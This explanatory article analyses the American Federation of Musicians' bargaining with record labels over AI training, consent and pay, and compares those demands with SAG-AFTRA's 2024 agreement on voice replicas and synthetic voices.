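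The terms of an expired contract can stay in use for years in this industry. The 2006 SRLA expired in January 2009, and the parties were still extending its digital payment terms in August 2015. Because the present wages stay in force, musicians keep their existing pay during a delay but go without a raise. The delay costs the labels very little, since no AI rate applies in the meantime unless the court finds one.

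The AFM launched its Human Made, Human Paid campaign on 20 October, two weeks before the talks were to resume. The Labor Heritage Foundation lists the campaign's demands as musicians' right to approve or refuse the use of their music to train AI, transparent credit, and payment both for AI use and from the labels' licensing deals. On its campaign page, the union calls these demands binding guardrails and says it is not fighting the technology.

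Of the union's demands, payment has the most precedent, as streaming and video games show. The union is asking for money from the licensing deals as well as for AI use. This suggests it wants a share of revenue, which the usual Article 21(a) wage would not provide.

Requiring session players' consent would be a much bigger change, because they have no veto over new uses now. If each player had one, a single violinist could keep an orchestral album out of a training set. The labels would surely resist that, and individual vetoes would be hard to manage across a catalogue of thousands of recordings. A workable version might let the union consent for everyone, or let players withdraw their recordings from future licences. It is unclear from the campaign's public demands which of these the AFM would accept.

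The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, bases its legal argument for consent on the right of publicity, which is a performer's right to control the commercial use of their identity. Owning the copyright in a recording doesn't give a label that right, so the label can't license it to an AI company. The argument is strong for a famous singer like Bette Midler, whom a federal appeals court allowed to sue over an advertisement that imitated her voice (*Midler v. Ford*, 1988). It is much weaker for most session players, because listeners rarely recognise them and a model trained on millions of recordings doesn't present its output as their work. It may help a guitarist with a famous sound, but it gives the union no general veto over training.

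In AFM Local 47's *SLRA Negotiations Report*, Caleb Vaughn, who represents working musicians in the negotiations, put modern systems for payment and record-keeping first among his priorities. The labels would need better records of who played in order to name players publicly or pay them individually. Vaughn also called for contract language prohibiting unethical uses of AI and for health care contributions that musicians can use.

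The AFM has already won some terms on AI from other employers. Its 2024 film and television deal included streaming residuals (payments for later use) and protections against AI. Written By's *Musicians Union Hits All the Right Notes*, in the screenwriters' union magazine, credits these gains to solidarity among Hollywood unions after the writers' 148-day strike in 2023, when musicians joined the picket lines. The film terms presumably don't set a price for training on existing records, since the union's lawyer conceded in July that no other AFM agreement deals with AI.

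### What singers have obtained

The singers' contract is the nearest model for the AFM because the same record companies signed it. Its AI terms took effect in 2024. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* covers two kinds of artificial voice and contains nothing on training.

| | Consent | Pay for session singers |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital voice replica:** a clone made only from one singer's recordings | Required before release, usually for each project | At least the fee for three tracks |
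| **Synthetic voice:** an AI voice that listeners can't identify as any real singer | None | Streaming payments to the singers' common fund |
| **Training:** use of existing recordings to build a general model | No term | No term |

A label that wants to release a track featuring a singer's cloned voice needs permission in a separate document that describes the intended use. An album counts as one project, so the singer needn't approve it song by song. If the singer has died, the label must try to get permission from whoever holds the rights, and if nobody can find that person, the union may decide. An artist who has earned at least $7 million in royalties from a label can instead give blanket consent as part of a sale of their catalogue.

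The remedies are modest. A singer who disputes the consent can ask the label to stop distributing the track, and has no further remedy if the label makes a good-faith effort to do so. If it doesn't, an arbitrator can order it to stop and award damages up to the label's net revenue from the track.

These rules don't cover Suno's or Udio's general models. A replica must be made "exclusively" from recordings of one person's voice, and those models are trained on recordings of enormous numbers of people. The agreement also excludes soundalikes, remixes and samples, and lets labels keep using familiar tools such as Auto-Tune. Its definition would fit a service built around one consenting star's voice much better than one that generates an anonymous soul singer on request.

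The labels agreed to make streaming payments for synthetic voices "as though a human performer had voiced the track", according to SAG-AFTRA's summary for members, *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025). This applies only when a label itself releases the track, the AI voice replaces singers whom the label would have hired under the contract, and American copyright law protects the recording. US copyright requires human authorship, so a track generated entirely from a short prompt probably wouldn't qualify.

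The agreement treats other media differently. If a label licenses a synthetic-voice track for a film, for example, it must report the licence to SAG-AFTRA and, if asked, bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". Universal's lawyer told Judge Ramos that the musicians' contract requires something very similar for AI. But when the labels meant to create a duty to negotiate in 2024, they spelled it out and included a ban on strikes during the negotiations. Article 21(a) has no such language. This gives the AFM a respectable argument against reading its clause as a promise to negotiate, although a later contract with a different union is only indirect evidence of what the musicians' clause means.

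The labels can also cite the singers' agreement, because it suggests that when the industry wanted to pay for AI, it negotiated specific terms and did not rely on old language about new uses. The singers' contract does have such language in its standard form for licensees, which bases payment on the SAG-AFTRA agreement "applicable in the relevant medium". That leaves much the same gap as Article 21(a) when no agreement applies. If the AFM wins its case, singers could try a similar claim over training, probably before an arbitrator, because their contract has an arbitration procedure.

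### From voices to instruments

The AFM could adapt the rule on synthetic voices fairly easily. If Warner released a track with generated strings in place of players it would have hired, it would pay the SPF as though musicians had performed. A rule on replicas would help session players less, because a replica has to be "readily identifiable" as a particular artist. It might protect a famous guitarist or drummer, who is more likely to be a royalty artist anyway.

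Neither rule would require payment for the conduct at issue in the lawsuit, the licensing of existing recordings to train another company's model. The AFM is asking for consent and payment for training, which is more than the labels gave singers in 2024. It has a better case than the singers had, because the labels now have licensing revenue to share. When SAG-AFTRA signed in April 2024, the majors hadn't yet sued Suno and Udio or made deals with them.

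The singers may get another chance soon. Their contract expires on 31 December 2026, and they and the labels had agreed to begin negotiating the next one by August. The duty to report and bargain over synthetic voices in other media expires the same day unless the parties renew it. The labels will therefore negotiate with both unions over AI at about the same time, knowing that each union will ask for any concession on training that the other wins.
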